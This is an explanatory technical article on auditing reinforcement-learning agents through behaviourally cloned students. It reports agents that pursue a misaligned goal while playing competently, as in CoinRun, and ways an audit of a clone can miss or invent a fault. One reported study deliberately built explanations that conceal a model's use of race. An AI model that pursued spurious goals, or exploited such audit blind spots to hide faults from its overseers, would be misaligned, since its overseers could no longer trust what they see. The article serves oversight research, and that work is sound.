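# When behavioural cloning copies an agent's misaligned cues along with its competence

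## What it means to clone an agent and audit the clone

Behavioural cloning trains a model to imitate another agent. An engineer records what the original agent observed and did, then uses supervised learning to train the new model to predict the actions from the observations. Because the copy can be smaller, faster or easier to read than the original, some researchers examine it to draw conclusions about the original. These conclusions can be wrong because two agents may choose the same actions based on different features of the situation, and the recorded actions are often consistent with both.

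### States, actions and policies

CoinRun, a simple platform video game that AI researchers use as a test bed, illustrates the terms used here. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A state is the situation at one moment, including where the player, the obstacles and the coin are. The program playing the game receives an observation of the state, which in CoinRun is the pixels on the screen. An action is a single move, such as a jump or a step to the right, and a policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and the horizon is the maximum number of steps it can last. The return is the sum of the rewards received during an episode. In CoinRun, the only reward is 10 for reaching the coin.

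An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries out actions, and the training procedure adjusts its policy towards higher returns. Cloning needs no rewards. It needs a teacher, the agent whose actions the engineer records, and a student, the policy that the engineer fits to the record. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe the fitting as a classification problem in which each state is an input and the teacher's action is its label. For N recorded pairs of a state sᵢ and an action aᵢ, training looks for the student policy π with the lowest cross-entropy loss:

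L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's action in state sᵢ. The loss for that state is about 0.01 if this probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so two students that assign the same ones get the same loss, even if they base their choices on different features.

Cloning is one case of distillation, which means training a student on a teacher's outputs. Those outputs can be chosen actions, full probabilities or numerical scores.

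### A capable agent with the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used CoinRun to show that an agent can play a game well and still have learned the wrong goal. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

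A cue is a feature of the observation on which a policy's action depends. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was in the same direction as the end of the level, so an agent could earn the full reward by running right. The direction of the level's end was a spurious cue because it predicted the correct action in the training data without being a reason for it. A spurious cue is misaligned when the teacher itself relies on it, and so competently does the wrong thing when the cue and the intended reason favour different actions. The evidence for a misaligned cue comes from conflict states, in which two candidate cues favour different actions, as when the coin in a CoinRun level is behind the player.

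This differs from a failure of competence. In conference slides, Langosco and colleagues compare the moved coin with a case in which they changed the contrast of the agent's view of the game, and the agent's skill broke down. They also formalise the distinction by comparing two explanations of an observed trajectory τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the average probability of τ over policies that pursue some goal, and the second, p_dev(τ), is the average over policies that act by fixed responses, with no goal assumed. If the return is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ), the failure is one of goals. In a small grid world, simulated trajectories that kept heading for the goal's old position were classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, compared with 0.07 for trajectories imitating an agent that had memorised one route and wandered at random elsewhere. The calculation becomes intractable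 in large environments, so in practice researchers diagnose the failure by watching what the agent does.

For an auditor the distinction matters because incompetence tends to show up in ordinary play, whereas a misaligned cue can leave ordinary play excellent.

The failure was easy to see, but the cue behind it was harder to identify because "run right" and "run to the wall" both fit what the agents did. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the player could pass through, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued to the right. Their training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just short of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. An auditor who examined only the critic would have misidentified the cue behind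 the original agent's actions, even before any cloning took place.

Including a few conflict states in training sometimes removes a cue like this, but not dependably. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels helped a great deal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why such a small share can fail. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and conflict levels make up a share α of training. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each conflict level and nothing on the rest, so its average return is at most α below that of the best policy. Training that stops within some margin ε of the best return can therefore produce this policy whenever α ≤ ε. In two of their three maze games, standard training kept producing agents that pursued the wrong goal until conflict levels made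 up around 10% of the total. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. A developer's assurance that the training data included some conflict states is thus weak evidence that the agent has no misaligned cue.

### Why anyone would audit the student

An auditor should run tests like the permeable wall on the agent itself if it is available. Often the agent is unavailable, or the auditor cannot understand it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two kinds of black box: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and one that its owner keeps secret.

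A student can help with both complexity and secrecy. The auditor can choose a kind of student that is readable. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) fits a linear policy to an opaque expert policy for financial trading to see what drives the expert's decisions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) uses decision trees as stand-ins for neural networks, for settings that require verification and accountability. If the system is secret, an outsider who can obtain records of its decisions can train a student on them, then inspect the student's internals and run it on any input. Efficiency is another reason to use a student, since distillation began as a way to transfer what a large, complex model had learned to a faster, simpler one.

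Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, gave an early statement of the whole idea, for the risk scores that courts, police forces and lenders use. They assumed an auditor who cannot submit even one new case to the scoring model. The auditor has a table of people, with some or all of the features the model used, the score each person received and what happened afterwards. The scoring model is the teacher. The student is an additive model: its output is a sum of separate contributions from single features and, optionally, pairs of features, and a reader can plot each contribution as a graph. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the teacher's score S and the student's score Ŝ over the T people in the table:

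L(S, Ŝ) = (1/T) Σ (S(xᵗ) − Ŝ(xᵗ))²

The auditor then trains another additive model on the same features to predict the real outcomes, and looks for features that the two models treat differently. If the student adds risk for some group and the outcome model does not, the scoring model may be penalising that group without justification.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on two scores whose makeup they partly knew. One was a weapon-possession score for police stops, which adds 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. The student recovered those weights and gave zero to every other feature. The other was a Chicago Police score. The police say it uses eight of the 16 features in the public data, and the student assigned no importance to the other eight, which include race and sex. This is a success because some of the unused features helped to predict the outcomes,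 and the student could have relied on them.

COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, was harder to copy. Tan and colleagues compared students ranging from a linear model to a far more flexible random forest, and all had a root-mean-square error of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding some 3,000 people to the training data lowered the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. The researchers suspected that the data lacked some features COMPAS uses, so they compared the student's errors with those of the outcome model. If the teacher uses a missing feature that also helps to predict outcomes, both models should tend to make errors on the same people. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores.

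### What can happen to a cue

Suppose the audit concerns one spurious cue, such as the direction of the level's end or a defendant's race. The teacher and the student may each rely on it or not.

| Outcome for the cue | Teacher relies on it | Student relies on it | What an audit of the student yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Yes | Yes | A correct finding of a fault |
| Lost | Yes | No | A missed fault |
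| Added by the student | No | Yes | A false alarm |
| Used by neither | No | No | A correct clean result |

The table applies to each cue separately, so a student can inherit one cue and lose another. It is also coarse, because a student may depend on a cue less strongly than its teacher does.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately left a teacher's cues out of a student model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then fitted several readable student models to it. One that could not use either feature agreed with the teacher on 98.2% of held-out cases, and one that could use both agreed on 98.9%. The researchers then showed law students either the teacher or one of the student models and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. The share who said yes was 9.1% among those who saw the teacher, 10% among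 those who saw the student model with race and gender, and 88% among those who saw the one without them. The groups were small, with 41 participants spread over four versions, but the gap is very large. Agreement with the teacher differed by less than one percentage point between these two student models, even though only one of them showed the use of race and gender. The experiment doesn't establish how often ordinary cloning loses a cue that the student model is free to use.

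The recidivism score COMPAS is the best-known candidate for an added cue. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model to COMPAS scores, found a large coefficient on race and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduced the coefficient but rejected the inference. COMPAS uses 137 variables, most of which outsiders lack, and race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. After subtracting their own estimate of how the score depends on age, they predicted the remainder with and without race as a feature. The error of their best model was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. If a student model can predict the scores almost as well without race, an accurate student that uses race is poor evidence that the teacher uses it too.

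Rudin and colleagues direct a similar criticism at Distill-and-Compare. A student that lacks some of the teacher's features will rely on whatever correlates with them, so its graphs will misrepresent how the teacher uses the features they share. Tan and colleagues' own test for missing features supports this worry. A false alarm is therefore likely, but it is unproven, because Rudin and colleagues' own reconstruction rests on assumptions that only the maker of COMPAS could check.

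Part of the disagreement is about what the auditor claims to have found. Tan and colleagues deliberately include race as an input to the student, because a model that never receives race can still reproduce racial bias through features that correlate with it. If the student depends on race, that may support the claim that people who are alike in the recorded features get different scores by race, but not the claim that the teacher takes race as an input. A student can therefore be a faithful audit target for the first claim, meaning that the finding would also hold of the teacher, and a misleading target for the second.

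Causal confusion, like missing data, can give a student an added cue. In this error, which can occur in sequential tasks, the student treats a correlate or an effect of the teacher's action as its cause.

### Three ways to match a teacher

Claims that a student "matches" its teacher can refer to very different tests. The weakest compares returns. Ringer and Tokic, for example, simplify a decision tree step by step and accept an edit if the tree's return is not appreciably worse afterwards. That rule is sensible for producing a good, readable policy, but it allows the tree's behaviour to diverge from that of the original agent. A higher return doesn't show that the copy is faithful either. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a decision tree that outperformed the agent it was meant to explain on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man,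 so the tree cannot have been an exact copy.

Agents with equal returns can also differ widely in the actions they choose. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained eight agents separately on Acrobot, a task in which the agent must swing up a two-link pendulum. All eight ended with the lowest possible return, −500. When Liu extracted a set of rules from the training logs of each of two agents, the two sets specified different actions in 77 of the 98 conditions that both covered.

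A stricter test compares actions on recorded states. This is the usual meaning of fidelity, and the SILVER study writes it as the share of states S in which the two policies choose the same action:

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π_student(s) = π_teacher(s)]

The bracket counts 1 when the actions agree and 0 when they differ. *ReShap* (2026) reports this figure separately from return for each of its readable students, which is good practice. However, the figure depends on the states used to compute it. For one type of agent in two Atari games, the recordings behind *ReShap* contained fewer than two distinct actions, so a student that always took the same action would have had perfect fidelity on them.

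The most demanding test compares actions after an intervention. The auditor changes one feature, such as the position of the coin, and checks whether student and teacher still act alike. Intervention agreement is the share of these altered states in which they do. Matching on recorded states does not guarantee it, and Gross and colleagues show why. They cloned 100 students from one dataset for a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The students differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers used a verification tool to work out every state each student could reach and what it did there, rather than sampling test runs. Across all reachable states, 82 of the students behaved identically, and all 82 completed the five jobs with certainty. Yet they differed in how sensitive they were to the input features. For example, some were more sensitive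 to fuel than to the taxi's horizontal position, while others were less sensitive to fuel.

The researchers then tested five of these students on a task with seven jobs instead of five. The teacher still succeeded every time, while the students' chances of success were 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. The longer task changes more than one feature, so the result does not show which difference in the students caused which failure, and some of the failures may be due to incompetence in unfamiliar states. However, observing the students on the original five-job task could not have distinguished them, no matter how long the observation lasted.

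### Two cues that almost always agree

Fidelity and intervention agreement can differ widely. Imagine a game with two actions, left and right, and two binary cues, one indicating the direction of the level's end and the other the direction of the coin. In a record of 10,000 states, the cues agree 99.9% of the time. The teacher follows the level's end, as the CoinRun agents did, and the student follows the coin. They choose different actions only in the 10 or so states where the cues disagree, so the student's fidelity is 99.9%.

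If the coin is instead placed to the left or right with equal probability, regardless of where the level ends, the cues are independent, and student and teacher act alike only half the time. More generally, if one cue points right with probability p and the other, independently, with probability q, the policies agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This equals one half whenever either cue points right half the time. If both point right 90% of the time, agreement is 82% even though the cues are independent. If the cues always point in opposite directions, agreement is zero. A figure for intervention agreement therefore means little unless the auditor also states how the cues were set.

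Fidelity alone is not enough to distinguish this student from a harmless one, such as a student that follows the teacher's own cue but errs at random in one state in a thousand.

| Student | Agreement on recorded states | Cues independent and balanced | Cues always opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the teacher's cue | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the teacher's cue, with random slips | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
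| Follows the other cue | 99.9% | 50% | 0% |

A student that follows the coin has lost the teacher's misaligned cue, so an audit of the student would miss the teacher's fault. If instead the teacher follows the coin and the student follows the end of the level, the 99.9% figure is the same, but the audit would find a fault that the teacher doesn't have.

The training loss also differs only slightly between the two cues. If a student assigns probability 0.99 to the action its cue recommends, its average loss over the record is about 0.010 with the teacher's cue and 0.015 with the other one. Training can respond to that gap, but if the other cue is easier to learn, or training stops early, the ten states in 10,000 where the cues disagree may not be enough to make the student learn the teacher's cue.

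A spot check is not much use either. An auditor who compares the two policies on 1,000 randomly drawn recorded states has a 37% chance of seeing no conflict state. A hundred states with independent, balanced cues would produce about fifty disagreements, but the record contains few such states. To find out what the teacher does in new ones, the auditor needs interactive queries, in which they choose a state, present it to the teacher and observe its action.

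## Working out what recorded demonstrations guarantee

An auditor who cannot query the teacher has only its recorded episodes and any student trained on them. Theorists have studied how closely such a student must resemble its teacher, but they usually measure how much return it loses rather than what an audit of it would show. Early results counted mistakes step by step and gave weak guarantees for long tasks. More recent work compares whole episodes and gives stronger guarantees, which an auditor can apply to misbehaviour as well as to return.

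### How one mistake leads to more

A student learns from states the teacher visited, but once it acts for itself, its actions help determine which states it sees. Researchers call the difference between these two sets of states covariate shift. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose slightly inaccurate grasp leads to observations that no demonstration contained. The robot is then more likely to make another mistake, and the errors compound.

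*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the extra loss that a student's departures from its teacher can cause. Suppose that teacher and student each take one definite action in any given state, and that each step of an episode incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Let eₜ be the probability that the student would act differently from the teacher in the state the teacher reaches at step t, and let e be the average of eₜ over the H steps of the episode.

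Until the student's first mistake, the two agents pass through the same states if the environment treats them alike. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ. In the worst case the student never recovers and pays the full cost at every step from t onwards, which makes H − t + 1 steps. The expected extra cost is then at most

Σ eₜ (H − t + 1) ≤ H Σ eₜ = H × He = eH²

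One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

Take a student with an error rate of 0.001 at every step of a 100-step episode. It stays on the teacher's path throughout with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so it leaves the path in about 9.5% of episodes. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the worst-case loss for a constant error rate as a sum over the time of the first mistake:

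He + (H − 1)e(1 − e) + … + e(1 − e)ᴴ⁻¹

In this example the sum is about 4.9 steps out of 100. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the expected loss would be 0.1 steps. The general bound, eH², is 10 steps. It is about twice the sum because it also covers students whose mistakes come early. A student that goes wrong at the first step in 10% of episodes, and never otherwise, has the same average error rate of 0.001 and can lose 10 steps on average.

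*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes tasks where performance worsens as fast as the bound allows, so the bound cannot be much improved knowing only e and H. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's example, cloning learns the task perfectly from a single recorded episode. The bound describes what a student with a given error rate might do, not how often cloning produces such a student.

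For an auditor, the 9.5% of episodes matter more than the lost return, because in them the student may enter states where the recordings contain no evidence of what the teacher would do. Any strange behaviour there may come from the student alone. This can happen in nearly one episode in ten even when per-step agreement is 99.9%.

### States missing from the recordings

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out how far cloning can reduce that rate in the simplest setting, where the states are few enough to list in a table. The student copies the teacher's action wherever the recordings show one, and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. If the teacher is deterministic, the student can make errors only in states missing from the recordings.

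Suppose the teacher reaches a certain state at a certain step with probability p. The chance that this happens in none of N recorded episodes but does happen in the next one is p(1 − p)ᴺ, which is never more than about 0.37/N. The chance stays small because common states are almost certain to be in the recordings and very rare ones seldom come up in the next episode. Summing over |S| states gives an error rate of order |S|/N, and the quadratic bound then gives an expected loss of order |S|H²/N. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, reducing this figure to one step's reward would take on the order of ten million episodes.

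Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no method can do better in the worst case, even if it can query the teacher while learning. But knowing exactly how the environment responds to each action lowers the exponent of H from 2 to 1.5 when the teacher is deterministic.

If the recordings don't include a state, the student's table holds an arbitrary action for it, so auditing that action reveals nothing about the teacher. A neural network student instead chooses its action by generalising from similar states in the recordings. Whether that action matches the teacher's depends on which features each relies on.

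### Comparing whole episodes

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) replaces the table with a policy class Π, the set of all policies that training could produce. For a neural network, this is every possible setting of the weights. The paper assumes that the class contains a policy identical to the teacher's, which is called realizability, and that the engineer trains with log loss, the cross-entropy loss commonly used in cloning.

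The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own transition probabilities. The environment's part is the same for every policy. The student with the lowest log loss is therefore also the one that makes the recorded episodes, taken as wholes, most probable. This lets Foster and colleagues compare distributions over trajectories and not single actions, using the squared Hellinger distance:

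D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

For each possible trajectory τ, take the square roots of the probabilities that the two policies give it, subtract one from the other and square the result, then add up over all trajectories. The distance is 0 if the policies produce every trajectory equally often, and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. With n recorded episodes, the student satisfies

D²(P_student, P_teacher) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

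with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class.

For a candidate policy at squared distance D² from the teacher, the chance that it makes the n recordings at least as probable as the teacher's own policy does is at most (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is no more than exp(−nD²/2). The chance that any candidate at that distance or farther does so is at most |Π| exp(−nD²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for D² gives the bound. The argument requires realizability, meaning that the teacher's own policy is among the candidates, because training then chooses a different policy only if it fits the recordings at least as well.

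The bound does not depend on the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. For a class of a million policies and 95% confidence, log(|Π|/δ) is about 16.8, so roughly 3,400 episodes guarantee a squared distance of at most 0.010. Real networks have far more than a million possible settings. For policies that are linear in d features, Foster and colleagues bound the squared distance at order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. If the bound for a network with millions of weights also grew in proportion to the number of weights, a few thousand episodes would guarantee almost nothing.

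For a deterministic teacher, the student's return is at most 4R × D² below the teacher's, where R is the largest possible total reward. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals H, and this bound grows in proportion to H instead of H². This is consistent with the tabular result, because a table with separate entries for every step has a log|Π| proportional to H, which restores the second factor of H. The improvement applies to policies that use the same rule at every step, as most neural networks do.

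Foster and colleagues checked the prediction by cloning trained agents on a simulated walking figure and on the Atari game Beamrider. They varied the length of the episodes and rescaled the rewards so that longer episodes could not earn more. On both tasks, the students' shortfall did not grow significantly with episode length. It did grow on a third task, closing brackets in the right order, which the researchers attribute to the more complex policy that longer strings require. They gave each student the same architecture as its teacher to ensure realizability, so the experiments are not evidence about smaller students.

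### From lost return to misaligned acts

These results hold for any teacher policy in the class, good or bad, and the reward can be any quantity with a bounded total. An auditor can therefore assign a reward of 1 to every episode that contains a particular misaligned act, such as running past the coin in CoinRun, and 0 to every other episode. The expected return is then the share of episodes in which the act occurs.

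*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the connection in general form. If the state includes the history of the episode so far, the largest possible gap in return, over all rewards with a total between 0 and 1, equals the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of trajectories, and it is at most the square root of D². So if the squared distance is 0.010, no kind of episode can differ in frequency between teacher and student by more than 10 percentage points. If a student ignores the coin in most episodes of the recorded environment, its teacher must do so in a large share of them too.

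The guarantee is much weaker for rare acts. Suppose that the teacher commits a misaligned act in 1% of episodes, while the student never does and otherwise produces the same episodes in the same proportions. Sorting episodes into those with the act and those without gives

D² = (√0.01 − √0)² + (√0.99 − √1)² ≈ 0.010

Some authors halve the sum when they define the squared Hellinger distance, which gives 0.005 here instead of 0.010 on Foster and colleagues' scale. A squared distance this small is still compatible with a student that never misbehaves and a teacher that misbehaves in about 1% of episodes, or about 10,000 in a million.

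Foster and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows directly from their definition. The same method gives the range of teachers that are compatible with other audit findings when the squared distance is 0.010 on their scale:

| Share of the student's episodes with the act | Lowest possible share for the teacher | Highest possible share for the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
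| 1% | about 0% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 40.1% | 59.9% |

A false alarm is also possible in the second row, because a student may misbehave in 1% of episodes even if its teacher almost never does.

The recordings can be better evidence about rare acts than the student. A teacher with a 1% rate would commit the act about 34 times in the 3,400 episodes of the earlier example. If an auditor can recognise the act and finds no case in those episodes, the teacher's rate is below about 0.09% with 95% confidence. That limit is less than a tenth of the one from a student with no observed cases. The guarantee doesn't cover the student's internals or its behaviour in situations missing from the recordings.

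### Outside the guarantee

The theorem compares the teacher's and student's trajectory distributions only in the environment where the engineer recorded the teacher. In CoinRun's original levels, the squared distance between a teacher that runs to the end and a student that heads for the coin can be zero, however differently they act once someone moves the coin. Similarly, Gross and colleagues' cloned taxi policies matched on five jobs but not on seven.

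*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) similarly argues that, in continuous control, fitting the teacher's actions guarantees a match only around the teacher's own trajectories. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) deals with environments whose dynamics change after training. It measures the mismatch between student and teacher by the probability that the student departs from the teacher, in either the original environment or the changed one, whichever is larger. Recordings from the original environment alone can't supply the probability for the changed one.

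The guarantee also covers only how the policies act, not which cue produces an action. Episodes in which two cues conflict can help identify the cue, but only if there are enough recordings. If the cues conflict in 1% of episodes, and the policies that follow each cue always act differently in those episodes, the squared distance between the policies is 0.02 on Foster and colleagues' scale. With a million candidate policies, the bound then needs about 1,700 episodes to rule out a student that follows the wrong cue. An auditor who reads the branches of a decision tree, or plots what each feature contributes, is making a claim about why the policy acts as it does, which the theorem does not support even when the squared distance is zero.

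Realizability, which requires that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly, is the assumption auditors are most likely to break on purpose. A shallow decision tree or a linear policy is readable because it can express so little, and for the same reason it probably cannot reproduce a large neural network. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) describes a student that cannot fully represent its teacher's policy as typical of distillation. Realizability also fails if the teacher's action depends on a feature that the student never receives, as may be the case with the recidivism score COMPAS.

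### When no available student matches the teacher

Theorists call the failure of realizability misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues studied it by comparing the student that training selects with the best student in the class. Their guarantee for log loss has this form:

D²(selected student) ≤ statistical error + C × D²(best available student)

More recordings reduce the statistical error but not the second term. Under realizability, the best student is a perfect copy and the second term vanishes. Otherwise C matters, and for log loss it can grow in proportion to the horizon. C also depends on how much less probability a student can give any single action than the teacher does.

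The proof uses a choice between two imperfect students, and a numerical example shows what can go wrong in an audit. In the example, each episode lasts 100 steps. Situation X arises in 23% of episodes, situation Y in 0.1%, and the rest are ordinary. The teacher performs act b at every step in Y and never elsewhere. Student A copies the teacher except in Y, where it performs b with probability 0.1 at each step. Student B copies the teacher except in X, where its first action is b with probability 0.2.

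| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per episode | 0.230 | 0.051 |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the teacher | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| Share of episodes containing act b (teacher: 0.1%) | 0.1% | 4.7% |

Training selects student B because its loss is lower, even though its behaviour is much further from the teacher's. More recordings would not change the choice. Whenever Y arises, student A incurs a loss at each of the 100 steps, for a total of about 230 per episode. Student B's loss in X comes from one step and is only about 0.22. If b is the misaligned act, an audit would find student B committing it almost 50 times as often as the teacher, mostly in a situation where the teacher never does.

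The ratio between the selected student's distance and the best student's can be arbitrarily large if students can assign extremely small probabilities to the teacher's actions. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that any method that chooses the policy for each step in turn, using only the steps up to that point, has a factor of order H in the worst case. This includes some methods that query the teacher. But in the task used for that proof, the best student's squared distance is only 2⁻ᴴ, which is negligible for long episodes, so the result doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary tasks.

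One method keeps C constant by comparing candidate students in pairs on whole trajectories, but it takes too much computation to be practical for large policy classes. If the recordings include the probability the teacher gave to each action it took, a more practical option is to mix a small amount of that probability into the student's own during training. This removes the problem of extremely small probabilities, though the factor of H remains.

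Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that C grows with the horizon because of the distance chosen to measure error. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P_teacher/P_student) over the teacher's trajectories, which is minimised by minimising log loss. With this measure, C stays constant however long the episodes are, while the statistical error grows in proportion to H. The two students' KL divergences equal their losses in the table, so student B is better by this measure and training correctly selects it. However, student A is a much closer guide for an auditor who wants to know how often the teacher performs b. The result strengthens the case for log loss as a training method, but it does not make the selected student a better guide to rare acts.

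Sometimes the recordings lack the necessary information, whatever the training method. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) constructs a one-step task in which the teacher usually takes a good action that no available student can take. The only good action the students can take appears in one in C recordings, where C now measures that rarity. Any method that uses only recordings then needs on the order of C × log|Π| of them to find the good student. Even if the method succeeds, that student would earn full reward but misrepresent the teacher's usual behaviour, because it would always do what the teacher does only occasionally.

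The direction of the KL divergence also affects which behaviours a limited student drops. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies the reverse divergence, which averages log(P_student/P_teacher) over the student's trajectories. Developers of language models use it because it lets a small student concentrate on the teacher behaviours it can represent. The paper shows that a learner can get guarantees of this kind from teacher recordings if the recordings include the teacher's action probabilities and the teacher gives enough probability to everything the students might do.

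Reverse KL is risky for an audit because a student can omit the teacher's fault with almost no penalty. In the earlier example, the teacher misbehaves in 1% of episodes and the student matches it except that it never misbehaves. The reverse divergence between them is log(1/0.99), or about 0.010. Under log loss, a single recorded instance of the misaligned act would give the same student an infinite loss.

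## Recognising cues that cloning adds

If the student adds its own cues, they cause false alarms in an audit. The student is more likely to add them in tasks that unfold over time, because each action changes what the agent observes next, and the student can use those changes to guess the next action.

### The brake light

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the problem through an example in which two students learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both students reach a low training loss, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, but because braking is what turns the light on, it never starts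 to brake.

The paper draws the general structure as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The previous state and action have arrows to every feature of the current state, but only some of those features have arrows to the teacher's current action. In the driving example, two chains start from the same pedestrian:

pedestrian ahead a moment ago → driver brakes → brake light is on now

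pedestrian ahead a moment ago → pedestrian still ahead → driver brakes now

The light and the current braking therefore tend to occur together, although the light does not cause the braking. The correlation also holds in recordings the engineer keeps out of training, so testing on them will not expose the error. It breaks down when the student drives, because the student's own actions now control the light.

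Causal theory expresses the difference with two probabilities. P(brake | light on), the share of recorded moments with the light on in which the driver brakes, is high. P(brake | do(light on)), the probability that this driver brakes if someone switches the light on regardless of the traffic, is no higher than with the light off. Cloning fits the first probability. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, predicting the teacher's actions after such interventions requires the correct causal graph. They look for that graph by querying the teacher or trying out candidate policies.

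### Showing students the previous action

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues cloned policies for MountainCar, where a weak car must rock its way up a hill, for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and for the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Some students received the teacher's previous action as input and others did not. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. In MountainCar and Hopper, it was added to the description of the state, and the comparison students received random noise in its place. Both groups had the same recordings and network architecture.

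All the students had almost no error on held-out recordings. With enough recordings, students that could not see the previous action earned rewards close to the teacher's, while those that could see it needed far more recordings to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the student that saw the previous action had the lower loss on held-out recordings but earned less reward. Ordinary overfitting does not explain that result, since an overfitted student does worse on held-out recordings.

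Wang and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in a more realistic setting, without attributing it to causal confusion. They cloned driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images, with and without a history of the car's past positions. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the results:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
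| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The student with the history predicted held-out actions better but drove little more than half as far. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, is normally at least 1 for a choice among discrete actions, so these values are probably on another scale and only their order is informative here. The ranges for interventions and collisions overlap, so the difference in distance is the more striking result, although it has no range.

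### Students that repeat themselves

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) trace many such failures to one cue, the teacher's previous action, and call the result the copycat problem. They expect it when the teacher's successive actions are strongly correlated and the student can work out the previous action from its observations. Both conditions are common, because a student often needs several recent observations. For example, a student driving a car needs two successive camera images to see how fast the car ahead is moving, but those images also reveal whether its own car was braking.

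Suppose a car that is already braking waits at a red light for 50 steps, then drives for 50 steps after the light turns green. A policy that only repeats the previous action predicts 99 of the 100 recorded actions correctly. When that policy controls the car, it never stops braking, so it disagrees with the teacher at all 50 steps after the light changes.

To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone, then compared the network's errors on the teacher's and student's trajectories. On all six simulated robots they tested, students that saw two successive observations were more predictable than their teachers. The squared error was about eight times smaller for the student on Hopper, and about 38 times smaller on a simulated humanoid. Students with a larger gap tended to earn a smaller share of their teacher's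 reward. One walking robot fell because its knee kept repeating the same movement, and some students controlling a simulated cheetah never started to move.

This test needs only trajectories from both policies, so an auditor can apply it without querying the teacher. The comparison with the teacher is essential because using the previous action is not always a mistake. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) note in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that policies often need the previous action to keep their movements smooth. If the teacher also depends on its previous action, the student has inherited the cue rather than added it.

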